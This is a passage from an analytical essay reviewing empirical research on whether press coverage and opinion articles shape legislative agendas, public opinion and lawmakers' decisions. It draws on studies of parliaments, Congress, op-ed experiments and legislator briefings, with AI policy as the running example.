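Fagan's account of the attempt to repeal the same health-care law in 2017 fits all three views. Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night television host, spoke on air about his newborn son's heart surgery. Over the following months, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities privately gave him details about the repeal bills, and in September he used them in a monologue that went viral. Fagan believes the monologue ended the last serious attempt at repeal. If so, publicity changed a decision, but the think tank's contribution was private, and the president had put the issue on the agenda. The bill had very few votes to spare, so it might have failed without Kimmel.

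An author can also benefit from one article in more than one way. An op-ed on AI in waterworks might attract no attention when it appears but earn its author a place on an advisory panel. Two years later, a dosing error makes forty people ill, and the ministry asks the panel to draft a law. The error put the issue on the agenda and the author influenced the law in private, but without the op-ed the author might never have joined the panel.

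The views differ on what would have happened without the article. People who think articles change decisions believe the ministry would have acted later or chosen another remedy. Those who stress standing and access would expect much the same law if the author had joined the panel by some other route. A sceptic would expect the ministry to pass a similar law anyway, perhaps with advice from someone else.

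### What is in dispute

Scholars disagree even about what to study. *One concept, many interpretations* describes some who ask whether the press or politicians act first, others who assume that politicians usually do and that the press amplifies what they start, and others who see no role for the press. Four disputes matter most for articles about AI.

| Question | If articles change decisions | If articles build standing and access | If articles follow power and events |
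|---|---|---|---|
| Does coverage move legislatures? | Hearings and bills increase after coverage does | Little happens at first, but the author later appears as a witness, adviser or drafter | Officials argue or act first, or an event moves both them and the press |
| Do articles persuade readers? | They change what readers think important, and perhaps their opinions | Perhaps, but only a few readers in office matter | Perhaps, but laws seldom change as a result |
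| Do the findings hold for AI? | Yes, and strongly, because the subject is new and confusing | Yes, because officials need outside help with the technology | Yes, especially where officials treat AI as a matter of security or trade |
| Does publication bring access, or follow it? | Either, and an unknown author can still affect an issue | Publication comes first | Access comes first, because editors want people close to power |

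Timing alone cannot show whether coverage influences legislatures. If coverage and hearings each lead to more of the other, as Wolfe and colleagues think, coverage will come first in some periods and second in others. A finding that the press usually follows Congress would count against the idea that articles start the process, but articles could still help keep it going.

An experiment showing that an op-ed changes its readers' opinions would not be enough to show that articles change decisions, because legislators would also have to notice the change and care about it. A failure to persuade readers would not rule out such an effect either, since in Baumgartner and Jones's account a change in what people pay attention to is enough.

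Publication may have unusually large effects in AI policy. McCombs finds that the press has most influence over people who consider a topic relevant but feel uncertain about it, which describes many people's attitude to AI. Even heavy coverage has little effect when people find a subject irrelevant. In McCombs's example, Americans heard a great deal about the Lewinsky scandal but did not judge President Clinton's record in office by it. Wolfe and colleagues add that an issue with a large community of experts in Washington is hard to reframe, because the experts have already heard most of the arguments. The expert community on AI is newer than the one on taxation, for example, so AI may be easier to reframe.

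Bennett expected indexing to work most consistently on military decisions, foreign affairs, trade and economic policy. If he is right, the more Washington treats AI as a contest with China, the harder outside authors should find it to publish views that no official shares. Culpepper's theory suggests that companies should lose more often on matters that parents and voters follow, such as chatbots for children, and do better on audits and definitions.

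The dispute over access is the hardest to settle by studying famous authors. Most of the people who wrote the Foreign Affairs essays on the AI race had served in government before the essays appeared, so they already had access. Younger researchers who have not worked in government would be a better test, especially if one could compare those whose articles a leading outlet accepted with similar researchers whose articles it narrowly rejected. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether an essay helped its author get a government post or whether the author was already a strong candidate for both publication and the post.

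## Does press attention change what legislatures take up?

If articles change decisions, legislators should take up an issue after the press does. Researchers mostly test this by choosing a list of topics, measuring each topic's share of the news and of parliamentary business every week or month, and checking which share changes first.

### How to test who leads

Comparing the two shares directly doesn't help much, because attention to most topics persists. Health is in the news and comes up in parliament every month, regardless of which raised it first. Researchers therefore use a lagged regression, which predicts one series from the past values of both. For example, they predict this week's parliamentary questions about a topic from last week's questions and articles. If including the articles improves the prediction, the press leads parliament in a statistical sense. They then check the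 reverse by predicting this week's articles from the same past values.

Suppose AI in the waterworks gets this much attention over five weeks:

| Week | Newspaper articles | Parliamentary questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 |

From week 2 onwards, the number of questions is exactly one, plus half the previous week's questions, plus one for every five articles published the previous week. For week 3, that makes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The last term is the estimated effect of the press, a fifth of a question per article. The reverse test gives no sign that questions produce articles, since coverage drops from ten articles to none while the number of questions doubles. A real study would need far more than five weeks of data, but the method is the same.

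Suppose that a dosing error made forty people ill at the start of week 2. Reporters wrote about it within hours. Members of parliament heard about it from the hospital and angry constituents, and none of them read the articles, but parliament didn't sit again until week 3. The table would look the same, and the regression estimate would still be a fifth of a question per article. A focusing event can make press coverage look influential whenever reporters react faster than parliaments, which they usually do.

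Controlling for the number of sick people would help only if newspapers covered some accidents heavily and ignored others that were just as bad. It would not help with op-eds that writers timed to appear just before a hearing.

### Questions in seven parliaments

Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues (2016), in *Do the media set the parliamentary agenda?*, applied the method to Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They had nine to seventeen years of data for each country, all from between 1995 and 2011. They sorted 97,634 parliamentary questions and more than 171,000 front-page newspaper articles into about twenty topics, and used radio bulletins for Denmark. Their monthly regressions also included each topic's share a year earlier, to allow for seasonal business.

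When a topic's share of the news rose by ten percentage points, its share of questions rose by about 1.3 points the next month. A ten-point rise in a topic's share of questions was followed by a rise of only 0.3 points in its share of the news. In separate analyses of each country, the effect of news on questions appeared everywhere except France, while the effect of questions on news appeared in only four countries.

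A 1.3-point effect from a ten-point gain in coverage is modest, and few topics ever gain that much. Most AI stories would probably fall under a category that combines space, science, technology and communications, which took up about 3.2 percent of the news and 2.0 percent of the questions. By the researchers' estimate, doubling the category's coverage would raise its share of questions to about 2.4 percent.

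Opposition parties responded to press coverage about twice as strongly as governing parties did. Vliegenthart and colleagues attribute the difference to news being mostly about what has gone wrong and who is to blame, which the opposition can use to attack the government.

They also expected the press to matter more where one party governs alone, as in Britain, Spain and, they say, France, though they admit it is a mixed case. Across all questions, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance because the opposition and governing parties reacted in opposite ways. The opposition's response to a ten-point rise in coverage was about 1.6 points under single-party government, compared with 1.0 under coalitions, while the governing party's response was 0.7 points instead of 1.5. So any greater press influence on parliament under single-party government comes from the opposition. An opposition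 facing one party knows whom to blame. In a coalition, members of a governing party can also use bad news to criticize their partners.

The result for the opposition is statistically weaker than that for governing parties. In separate analyses of each country, the opposition was clearly more responsive than the government only in Belgium and Spain.

These findings fit the idea that politicians use coverage when it suits them. A think tank's article about unreported dosing errors would then be most useful to an opposition member already looking for grounds to criticize the minister. The minister's own party might ignore the same article even if its argument was good.

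The study has two limits that matter for op-eds. It measured front-page news, where op-eds don't appear, so an op-ed's author would have to influence reporters before this effect could help. It also measured parliamentary questions, which belong to the symbolic agenda. Vliegenthart and colleagues suggest that when legislatures draft and pass laws, the press might follow politics rather than drive it.

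Earlier studies disagreed about whether the press affected politicians at all. *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda*, an overview of the field, reports only eighteen empirical studies of the question by the mid-2000s, then more than thirty between 2005 and 2015. In *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (2006), Walgrave and Van Aelst tried to turn the contradictory results into a preliminary theory, arguing that the media's influence depends on circumstances. According to *One concept, many interpretations*, these include which media and which political agenda a researcher measures, the type of issue, the country and the period.

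Studies of single countries illustrate some of these conditions. In Denmark, negative news prompted more political reaction than positive news. American researchers found politicians more responsive to coverage of foreign policy, and a Canadian study found that the effect varied by type of issue. But for someone who wants a law, the most important condition is which political agenda is involved, because the press affects questions and speeches more than bills and budgets.

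### An experiment with random publication dates

A researcher can rule out focusing events by letting chance decide when articles appear. King, Schneer and White (2017) did this with real news outlets in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, after almost five years of building relationships and negotiating agreements. They recruited 48 mostly small outlets, including The Nation, The Progressive and Ms. Magazine. Of the 48, 33 took part in the randomised experiments and the rest helped with trial runs.

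For each experiment, the researchers chose one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration, climate or water. Two to five outlets then agreed on a specific subject within that area, and each wrote roughly one article about it, which could be an investigation, interview or opinion piece. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no big news on the subject, and tossed a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish in. An unexpected event was therefore equally likely to fall in either week.

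The team ran 35 such experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. On the first day, Twitter posts about the whole policy area rose by 19.4 percent. The effect then faded and was gone by about the sixth day. Over the week, the articles led to 13,166 extra posts, or 62.7 percent of an average day's volume. Total discussion over the six days therefore rose by a little over ten percent. If people normally wrote 100 posts a day about water policy, they would have written about 663 in that time instead of 600.

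The balance of opinion in the posts also moved by 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took. Some readers may have changed their minds, or people who already agreed may have spoken up. (In later experiments with a German news site, Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, found large effects on what readers knew but about none on their policy preferences.)

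This is much better evidence of causation than any lagged regression, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each experiment was expensive, so King and colleagues stopped adding new ones once the result passed the usual test of statistical significance. They explain that a rough confidence interval would therefore run from about zero to about twice the estimate, though values near the middle are more likely.

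The experiment also differs from ordinary op-ed writing in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Several outlets published on the same subject at once, support that a lone op-ed doesn't have. The researchers also chose quiet weeks and avoided breaking news, whereas op-ed editors want articles tied to the news of the day. The outlets were also small. The researchers looked for comparable stories in The New York Times and found one, on fracking and drinking water, after which discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 percent in a day. However, they had picked that example by hand, and its publication date was not randomized.

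More discussion does not necessarily lead to legislation, and this experiment did not count hearings, bills or votes. The extra posts came to about a hundredth of what a new episode of the television drama Scandal produced, and most appeared within a few days, while a bill usually takes months. A legislator who noticed the posts would still have to put their subject ahead of others already waiting.

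### Whose attention legislators follow

In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) studied whether members of Congress respond to what people discuss, and to which people. They collected the 651,116 tweets that members sent in 2013 and 2014, along with tweets from 36 large media outlets and four samples of the public. The samples were random American users, people who followed major news outlets, and supporters of each party, identified by the politicians they followed. An algorithm grouped the members' words into topics, from which the researchers kept 46 political issues, none of them AI.

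Monthly data can show that politicians and the public care about the same issues, but not which group turned to an issue first if the other followed within days. Barberá and colleagues therefore used daily data and a version of the lagged regression that handles all the groups at once and includes the previous seven days.

Members of Congress followed their own supporters most closely. If an issue jumps for one day from nothing to ten percent of what Democratic supporters post about, the model predicts that Democrats in Congress will give it about three extra percentage points of attention in total over the next fifteen days. The same jump among random users would produce about two points from Democrats and one and a half from Republicans. The response to people who followed the news but were not selected as party supporters fell in between. Members also led the public, but less strongly.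 After a jump among Republicans in Congress, Republican supporters added only about 1.25 points.

The comparison slightly overstates the public's role, because politicians talk about politics far more than other people do, and large jumps in attention are therefore more likely to start with them.

Members of Congress followed the press's choice of issues more than the press followed theirs. News outlets responded more to party supporters and other people who follow politics than to politicians. This suggests that reporters take cues from their audience as well as from officials. It doesn't quite refute indexing, which is about the range of views in the news rather than the choice of issues.

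Combining these results with the experiment gives a rough sense of scale. Suppose water policy makes up two percent of what Democratic supporters post about. A group of articles like those in the experiment would add the equivalent of about 1.25 percentage points on a single day. If Democrats in Congress responded in proportion, the share of their tweets about water policy would rise by about 0.4 points in total, or about two extra tweets at the roughly 420 a day they were sending at the time. The real response is not proportional, and a small increase can matter a lot when an issue is close to getting wide attention. Still, two extra tweets from more than 250 members would be hard to notice.

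Barberá and colleagues say that their method cannot rule out hidden common causes. The 46 issues they studied include Ebola, the Malaysia Airlines crash in Ukraine and the National Security Agency surveillance scandal. Events like these reach politicians, reporters and the public at the same time, so whoever posts first will seem to lead. Party supporters may be quicker than a congressional office, where tweets probably need approval.

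Andreu Casas, who worked on that study, later helped carry out a similar one on state legislators, *Bottom Up?* (2026), which uses more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021. State legislators consistently took up what members of Congress were discussing, and also responded to the public in their own states. According to *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary by CSMaP, the research centre behind the study, partisans who follow state politics closely had the most influence among constituents. State and local media had a moderate effect. National outlets such as CNN and Fox News had no substantial effect, and neither did the president.

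This matters for AI because states such as California and Texas have passed their own AI laws. An author who wants another state to do the same might reasonably choose a regional paper over a more famous national one. A national article could still reach state legislators indirectly, if members of Congress took up its subject first. In both studies, though, the change was in what legislators posted about, which is part of the symbolic agenda.

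### Bills and votes

Most laws pass without press attention. In *Lawmaking and News Making*, Van Aelst, Melenhorst and colleagues searched fifteen national newspapers for articles about 603 Dutch laws that ministers or members of parliament had introduced in three parliamentary years between 2006 and 2011. The search for each law ran from two years before its introduction to a year after its publication. Only 22 percent of the laws got any coverage, and 11 percent got five articles or more. A law on getting people on sickness benefit back to work got no articles, while one that opened up the postal market got 793.

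Budget laws pull these figures down, since 96 percent of them got no coverage. But even among the other laws, two-thirds got none.

Newspapers mostly covered laws that politicians were already arguing about. Of the laws that passed on a divided vote, 26 percent got at least five articles, compared with 7 percent of those that passed unanimously or as a formality. Coverage also rose with the number of members who spoke in the debate. So if heavily covered bills had a harder time in parliament, the difficulty might have caused the coverage.

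Melenhorst (2017), in *Media and lawmaking*, found that Dutch bills with more press coverage also attracted more amendments and more motions (formal requests to the government). Melenhorst then examined three heavily covered bills, on top public salaries, employment law and student finance, and interviewed people who had worked on them. Politicians very rarely introduced an amendment even partly because of something in the press. It is likelier that big reforms attract both reporters and amendments than that coverage prompts the amendments. Melenhorst concluded that coverage had a negligible effect on the content of the laws and on who supported them.

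Part of the reason is that the Dutch parliament itself decides rather little. The government writes almost all bills, often to carry out a deal between coalition parties or with employers and unions, and most of the important decisions are made before a bill reaches parliament. Members of the US Congress introduce their own bills and depend more on local voters, so the press may well matter more to them. An American author probably has more chances than a Dutch one to affect a bill, but it is hard to say how many more.

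The law on top salaries is the most informative of the three cases because it shows what the press did and didn't affect. Melenhorst (2015), in *The Media's Role in Lawmaking*, found 1,006 newspaper and magazine articles on top salaries from the two years the bill was before parliament. Most attacked the pay of a particular hospital director, housing manager or other official. Only 11 percent of the coverage mentioned the bill.

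All 26 parliamentary questions about top salaries were immediate reactions to news coverage. A typical question began by asking whether the minister had read a certain article. In the main debate in the lower house, five of the eight members who took part cited that day's newspapers. One of them said this was a way to reinforce an argument, and that the articles had not determined its content.

By contrast, nobody Melenhorst interviewed described any of the seventeen amendments members introduced as a direct response to an article. News stories were about individual scandals, while an amendment had to set a general rule, such as which sectors the pay limit would cover. Reporters took little interest in such details, and only four articles mentioned any of the amendments. One member who tried to get coverage for a proposal found that it didn't involve enough conflict for reporters.

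The questions' one lasting effect was to make the bill hard to withdraw after members had heavily amended it, because ministers had repeatedly promised in their answers that the law would deal with the problem. Attention on the symbolic agenda can thus commit a government to act on the substantive one. A minister who answers every question about chatbots or dosing errors by pointing to a coming AI law may end up in the same position.

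In the United States, press coverage may slow bills down. Wolfe found that among the laws Congress passed in 2005 and 2006, those with more coverage took longer to pass, even after controlling for other factors, although at high levels of coverage this effect weakened over time. Wolfe attributes the delay to the newcomers that publicity draws into a debate. In a thesis on immigration, Schuck (2025) also found that heavy media attention to illegal immigration slowed the bills that passed, and that it could also kill bills before they got out of committee.

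Cause and effect may be hard to separate here as well. A bill that divides Congress tends to take longer and make better news, and any bill that takes longer gives reporters more time to write about it. Van Aelst and colleagues found that Dutch laws got slightly more coverage for every extra week they took.

Melenhorst found that coverage had no effect on the speed of Dutch bills, and suggests that the rules explain the difference. Dutch bills survive elections, and one had been pending for 26 years, so opponents gain little from delay. In the US, a bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress must start again. Sponsors of an AI bill therefore have reason to be careful about publicity late in a Congress, because opponents might only need an argument that holds up until it ends.

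The evidence is thinnest on votes. In the Dutch salary case, Melenhorst found no sign that coverage changed how parties voted on amendments. Both houses passed the whole bill unanimously, but according to one senator, parties with doubts supported it partly because it was going to pass anyway and partly with the coverage in mind. Some senators managed or supervised organisations of the kind the law would regulate, so a vote against it could have looked like self-interest.

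One member of the lower house told Melenhorst that the law would never have come about without media attention to top salaries. That may be right, though politicians are known to call the press very powerful and may overestimate its influence. The attention had also lasted more than a decade, almost all of it hostile to high salaries, until hardly anyone in parliament would defend them. An op-ed could be a small part of a campaign like that, but none of these studies measured what a single article contributed to a bill or a vote.

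## Do opinion articles change the minds of those who read them?

An op-ed might influence a law by persuading voters, or by persuading legislators and their advisers. Coppock and colleagues tested op-eds on members of the public and on people who work in politics and policy.

### An experiment with five op-eds

The team first recruited 3,571 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them a dollar per survey. It randomly assigned each person to read one of five op-eds or nothing. Everyone then answered the same questions about all five subjects. The team asked the questions again after 10 days and after 30 days, without showing the article again. Of the original group, 84 percent replied to the second survey and 69 percent to the third.

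All five articles had run in national publications, and participants saw them with the original masthead and typeface. A Newsweek article argued that users should pay for infrastructure such as the Amtrak railway. The Wall Street Journal had published a defence of climate sceptics and a proposal by Senator Rand Paul for a flat income tax. A New York Times article proposed giving veterans vouchers for private health insurance, and one from USA Today defended Wall Street.

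For the second experiment, the team emailed 32,498 journalists, congressional staff, think-tank scholars, lobbyists, financiers and other professionals. About one in fifteen, or 2,181 people, took part. The team did not pay them, because many officials are not allowed to accept gifts. The team expected a smaller sample, so it dropped the climate article, and it sent only one follow-up survey, after ten days.

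The researchers combined the four or five questions on each subject into a scale and measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary among people who read no op-ed. Members of the public moved towards the op-ed's position by 0.52 standard deviations on average, and professionals by 0.28. These averages come from *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, a list of ten corrections, none of which changes the paper's conclusions. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.52 moves an average person past about 70 percent of those who read no op-ed, and a shift of 0.28 past about 61 percent.

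| Subject of the op-ed | Effect on the public | Effect on professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Amtrak | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Climate | 0.28 | Not tested |
| Flat tax | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Veterans | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Wall Street | 0.70 | 0.57 |

On the four articles that both groups read, the public's average was 0.58, so professionals moved about half as much. The flat tax article's effect on professionals was too small to distinguish from chance on the combined scale, but their answers to the question the researchers had chosen in advance as the most important moved by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale. The veterans article moved professionals a little on the combined scale and hardly at all on the main question. I would not put much weight on either result.

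Professionals may have changed their views less than the public because they had heard more of the arguments before. They may also have read more hastily, since they spent an average of 17 seconds less on the articles (corrected from the 25 to 45 seconds reported in the original paper). But haste can't explain the gap on the veterans article, where it was widest, because professionals spent 31 seconds longer on it than the public did.

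Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, but they did not simply give libertarian answers throughout. Those who read about Wall Street mostly did not become more libertarian about railways or taxes. The effects fell to about half their original size within ten days, then hardly changed through day 30. Coppock and colleagues suggest that part of the effect fades because an article brings certain considerations to mind only temporarily, while the rest lasts because readers retain the information it gave them.

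### Readers of both parties

All five articles argued for libertarian positions, and in the public sample they persuaded Democrats as well as Republicans. Republicans moved further, by 0.88 points on the seven-point questions compared with 0.58 for Democrats. Among professionals, the differences between parties were too small to distinguish from chance.

In *This column will probably change your mind* (2018), an op-ed about their own study, Ekins, Coppock and Kirby report that 42 percent of Democrats who had not read the Amtrak article agreed with its author, compared with 55 percent of those who had. Among Republicans, agreement was 69 percent without the article and 89 percent with it. Both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap between them did not narrow.

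This suggests that a good article is unlikely to settle a partisan dispute, but an author may not need it to. A bill that is a few votes short needs a few people to change their minds, even if they still disagree with one another.

The experiment provides less evidence about agenda-setting, because most of the main questions were about what people thought of a policy or an institution, not how much it mattered to them. The question closest to measuring importance was whether climate change was a crisis, no problem at all or something in between. The climate article moved answers by 0.43 points towards "not a problem", the smallest effect on any of the five main questions in the public sample. According to *Influencers*, a short article on the study in Yale Alumni Magazine, it is impossible to say whether any of these changes would affect how people vote.

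### The cost of changing a mind

Coppock and colleagues also estimated what it costs to change one reader's mind:

cost per mind changed = cost of the op-ed ÷ (number of readers × share of readers who change their minds)

They counted a person as agreeing with the author if their score was above the median for people who read nothing, so half of that group agreed by definition. Reading the article raised agreement by 20 percentage points among the public and by 12 among professionals.

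The number of readers is much less certain. The New York Times had a circulation of about 2.13 million in print and online, and an internal survey found that 95 percent of readers read the opinion section. The researchers assumed that a quarter of those people read a given op-ed, which gives about 507,000 readers. The same method gives an average of about 400,000 across the four publications. For USA Today and Newsweek, the researchers also guessed the share who read the opinion pages.

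In the most favourable case, an op-ed costs $5,000 and changes the minds of 20 percent of 400,000 readers, or 80,000 people, at about six cents per person. In a more cautious case, it costs $50,000 (the price of an advertisement of similar size in the Times) and changes the minds of 10 percent of 200,000 readers, at $2.50 per person. Coppock and colleagues consider any figure from 50 cents to three dollars per person reasonable.

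The guess of one quarter is not based on data, and it is ambiguous. The paper describes it as the average number of op-eds a person reads, out of three to six published each weekday. If so, the quarter covers all of the day's op-eds together, and if there are four, each gets about 100,000 readers instead of 400,000.

The first two rows of this table are the paper's own cases. The other rows are illustrations, and they use a smaller change in agreement because about half of the effect disappears within ten days.

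| Case | Cost | Readers | Change in agreement | Cost per mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | $5,000 | 400,000 | 20 points | $0.06 |
| Cautious | $50,000 | 200,000 | 10 points | $2.50 |
| Four op-eds share the readers | $25,000 | 100,000 | 10 points | $2.50 |
| One opinion reader in fifty reads it | $25,000 | 32,000 | 10 points | $7.81 |
| Specialist website | $5,000 | 5,000 | 6 points | $16.67 |

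Even the last figure is not high if the people persuaded include some who draft laws. The average cost per mind changed gives equal weight to a retired reader in Ohio and the counsel to a Senate committee, but any think tank would value persuading the counsel more.

The results also depend on how a changed mind is defined. If agreement means scoring above the bottom quarter of people who read no article, the articles changed 13 percent of minds among the public and 6 percent among professionals. The researchers acknowledge that they did not choose a definition before seeing the data.

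An op-ed can have a large effect on its readers and almost none on public opinion as a whole. By the paper's estimate, about 0.2 percent of American adults read even a very successful op-ed. If a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. In a congressional district with 600,000 adults, that would be 120 people. No poll would detect a shift that small, and their representative would probably never hear from most of them.

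### Limits and safeguards

Participants were given an article to read, whereas newspaper readers can skip anything that looks dull or disagreeable. Participants also saw no reply from the other side, while someone who reads in a newspaper that America must win the AI race may well come across an article the same week that denies there is a race. For such reasons, Coppock and colleagues say their estimates may be an upper bound.

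They expect that liberal or conservative op-eds would work about as well as libertarian ones, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it. National publications had also accepted all five articles, so these may be more persuasive than the average op-ed a think tank produces.

The Cato Institute paid for the participants' rewards and employed two of the three researchers, and its scholars had written four of the five articles. Cato publishes hundreds of op-eds a year, so it has an obvious interest in finding that they work and in publicizing the result.

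Cato agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found. The researchers registered most of their analyses beforehand and identified those they had not. They ran the experiment on two very different groups. They also deposited their data, and the figures in the errata were recalculated from that data. I think these safeguards address fairly well the worry that someone manipulated the results, but they do less to address concerns about the choice of articles and the artificial setting.

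The setting in which people read an article can greatly affect how much it changes their attitudes. Coppock and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Jerit, Barabas and Clifford tested newspaper articles both in a laboratory and in ordinary life. In the laboratory, the articles had large effects on some attitudes. In ordinary life, only one of 17 measures showed a significant effect on attitudes. The German experiments mentioned earlier also found almost no effect on policy preferences, though an article written to persuade might have a larger one.

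### Newspapers in ordinary life

For *Does the Media Matter?* (2009), Gerber, Karlan and Bergan found 3,347 households in a Virginia county that said in 2005 that they took neither the liberal Washington Post nor the conservative Washington Times. About a month before an election for governor, the researchers gave randomly chosen households a free ten-week subscription to one paper or the other, and gave the rest nothing. They interviewed 1,081 people a week after the election.

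Neither newspaper had a significant effect on what people knew about the news or on their opinions about Iraq, the president and other national matters. Yet among those who voted, people who had received the Post were 11 percentage points more likely to choose the Democrat, and those who had received the conservative Times were 7 points more likely, though the Times result was statistically weaker. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the news that autumn was bad for Republicans in both newspapers. The sample was also small, so chance may have hidden a difference between the two.

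This study could not have shown that op-eds persuade people only in experiments. People who received the Post were only about nine percentage points more likely than the control group to say they read a newspaper several times a week. If the views of all those extra readers had shifted by half a standard deviation, the average for the whole group would have shifted by less than 0.05 standard deviations, too little for the study to detect. The survey also asked about the main news of the season, not about the subject of any particular op-ed.

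Years of coverage may change readers' minds even if ten weeks cannot. In *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion*, Foos and Bischof (2022) studied the effects of a boycott of The Sun, Britain's most popular tabloid, across much of Merseyside, the area around Liverpool. In April 1989, a crush at Hillsborough football stadium killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The Sun falsely blamed the supporters and accused them of robbing the dead. The boycott that followed has lasted more than thirty years.

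The Sun also strongly opposed European integration. Coders judged 80 percent of a sample of its editorials on Europe from 1996 to 2016 to be Eurosceptic, compared with 6 percent at its rival, the Daily Mirror. People gave up The Sun because of a football disaster, not its views on Europe, so Foos and Bischof could treat the boycott as a natural experiment. They used annual surveys up to 2004 to compare the change in Merseyside with that in the rest of northern England.

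The share of people in Merseyside who said they read The Sun fell from 18 to 7 percent, but did not change elsewhere. Support for leaving the European Union (or its predecessor) fell by 11 percentage points more in Merseyside than in the comparison areas, with estimates ranging from 7 to 17 points depending on the model. The fall was largest among unskilled workers, who had been the most likely to read the paper.

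Other causes could have produced the same pattern. Merseyside received extra European money, but only from 1994, after most of the change in opinion. The decline of local industry had been worst in the 1970s and early 1980s. Foos and Bischof also checked whether growing support for the Labour Party could explain the result, and the result held up.

I find the size of the effect hard to take at face value. Readership and Euroscepticism both fell by 11 points. If only people who gave up the paper changed their views, nearly all of them would have had to stop wanting to leave the EU. Former readers may have influenced their families and friends, and many people switched to the Mirror, which was friendlier to Europe. But a later study of the same boycott, described in Trinity College Dublin's *Did the Sun boycott make Liverpool more leftwing?*, found that The Sun's former core readers became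 more likely to support Labour, while opinions on European integration did not shift as much.

The boycotted newspaper repeated one message for decades to people who mostly bought it for sport and celebrity news, which is very different from a researcher publishing an op-ed. The idea of an AI race is somewhat closer, because officials, companies and journalists have repeated it since 2017, although its critics also get published.

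### What officials read

An article that cannot move national opinion may still reach the few hundred people who matter for a given decision. Paul Avey and Michael Desch surveyed senior national security officials about their use of academic work, and introduced the survey in *What do policymakers want from academics?* (2013). Of 915 officials from the Clinton and both Bush administrations, 234 replied, according to LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014), a blog post about the results. The gap between what scholars were trying to produce and what officials needed was widest among the most senior officials. It also tended to be wider among the more educated ones, perhaps because they knew the limits of advanced methods.

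The Center for Political Studies (2018) summarises the survey as finding that officials regularly followed research on national security and hoped to draw on its substance, but doubted the relevance of the most technical approaches. This should suit op-ed writers, who have no room to explain technical methods.

Avey and Desch then joined TRIP, an international relations research project at the College of William and Mary, to survey a wider range of officials. *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?* (Avey, Desch and colleagues, 2021) covers trade and development as well as national security. In TRIP's *Policymaker Report 2017* (2017), officials rated how important various sources were to their jobs.

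| Source | Very important | Somewhat important |
|---|---|---|
| Classified reports | 69.5% | 22.3% |
| Newspapers and magazines | 62.9% | 29.5% |
| Think-tank reports | 42.4% | 52.8% |
| Policy journal articles | 35.5% | 54.1% |
| Scholarly journal articles | 18.9% | 45.9% |
| Television and radio | 12.5% | 34.5% |
| Blogs | 11.3% | 43.0% |
| Academic books | 7.2% | 42.1% |

Officials ranked newspapers and magazines second in importance only to secret intelligence. Think tank authors who want officials to see an argument therefore have a reason to publish it in a newspaper as well as in a report. But the question did not separate opinion from news, and officials may value newspapers for overnight news without ever reading the op-eds. They may also consider a source important even if it has never changed their minds.

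When asked how scholars should contribute to policy, the same officials could choose several answers. Informal advice was the most popular, at 87 percent, just ahead of creating new knowledge, at 84 percent. Only 46 percent wanted scholars to take part formally. This fits the view that an article is most useful as an introduction to its author, though officials who answer a survey from academics probably like academics more than their colleagues do. That problem has got worse, as only about 8 percent of the officials contacted replied to the later wave in TRIP's *Policymaker Report 2022*, which ran from November 2022 to January 2023.

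### Giving the research to legislators directly

An author could also take the argument to legislators in person instead of publishing it in a newspaper. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tried this in an unnamed state legislature in 2015. He was an unpaid intern for its veterans caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs.

Zelizer prepared one-page summaries of 16 real bills, each covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. He asked 76 legislators to meet, and all agreed. Each heard about four bills, which Zelizer picked at random. He could then compare how often legislators cosponsored a bill (publicly put their names to it) with and without a briefing.

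Legislators cosponsored a bill 8.1 percent of the time without a briefing and 13.5 percent of the time with one. Gaining one extra cosponsor therefore took about twenty briefings, or about five meetings, since each meeting covered four bills. In the published version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer describes the effect of a briefing as a 60 percent increase over the normal rate.

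The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor as for bills that did not. Everyone had presumably heard of the floor bills by then, which suggests he did more than remind legislators that a bill existed.

One bill had a serious drafting error, which the briefing criticized. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, and 93 percent of the legislators who had no briefing on the bill voted for it. Support was about 17 points lower among those who were briefed. This is rare experimental evidence that information can change a vote, but it comes from a single bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards. It is at least encouraging for writers who, like Bullock on GAAIA, write about defects in a draft.

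The briefings worked mainly on legislators who were already inclined to support a bill's sponsor and had little effect on the others. In the op-ed experiment, by contrast, people on both sides shifted their views, though agreeing in an anonymous survey is easier than signing a colleague's bill.

Information also spread between legislators. Most members shared a suite with one or two others, usually people they had chosen. In *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019), Zelizer estimated that a briefing had 80 percent as much effect on an officemate as on the person who received it. In an interview for Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, he put the figure at about 60 percent. The effects took some weeks to appear. Legislators who had attended the briefings began to sign on around the eighth or ninth week of the session, and their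 officemates from about the tenth.

Something similar seems to happen in Congress. Christian Fong told Grossmann that when a member joins a committee in the middle of a term, colleagues who usually cosponsor that member's bills vote with the member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. An author who convinces one specialist might therefore gain several votes even if no one else reads the article.

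Suppose a legislature has 100 members and one in ten reads an op-ed about a bill. Even if reading it did as much as a briefing, the op-ed would gain the bill half a cosponsor on average, while briefing all 100 members would gain it about five. But an op-ed takes much less time, and a congressional office is harder to get into than a state legislator's. Zelizer doubts that he would have got so many meetings in Washington.

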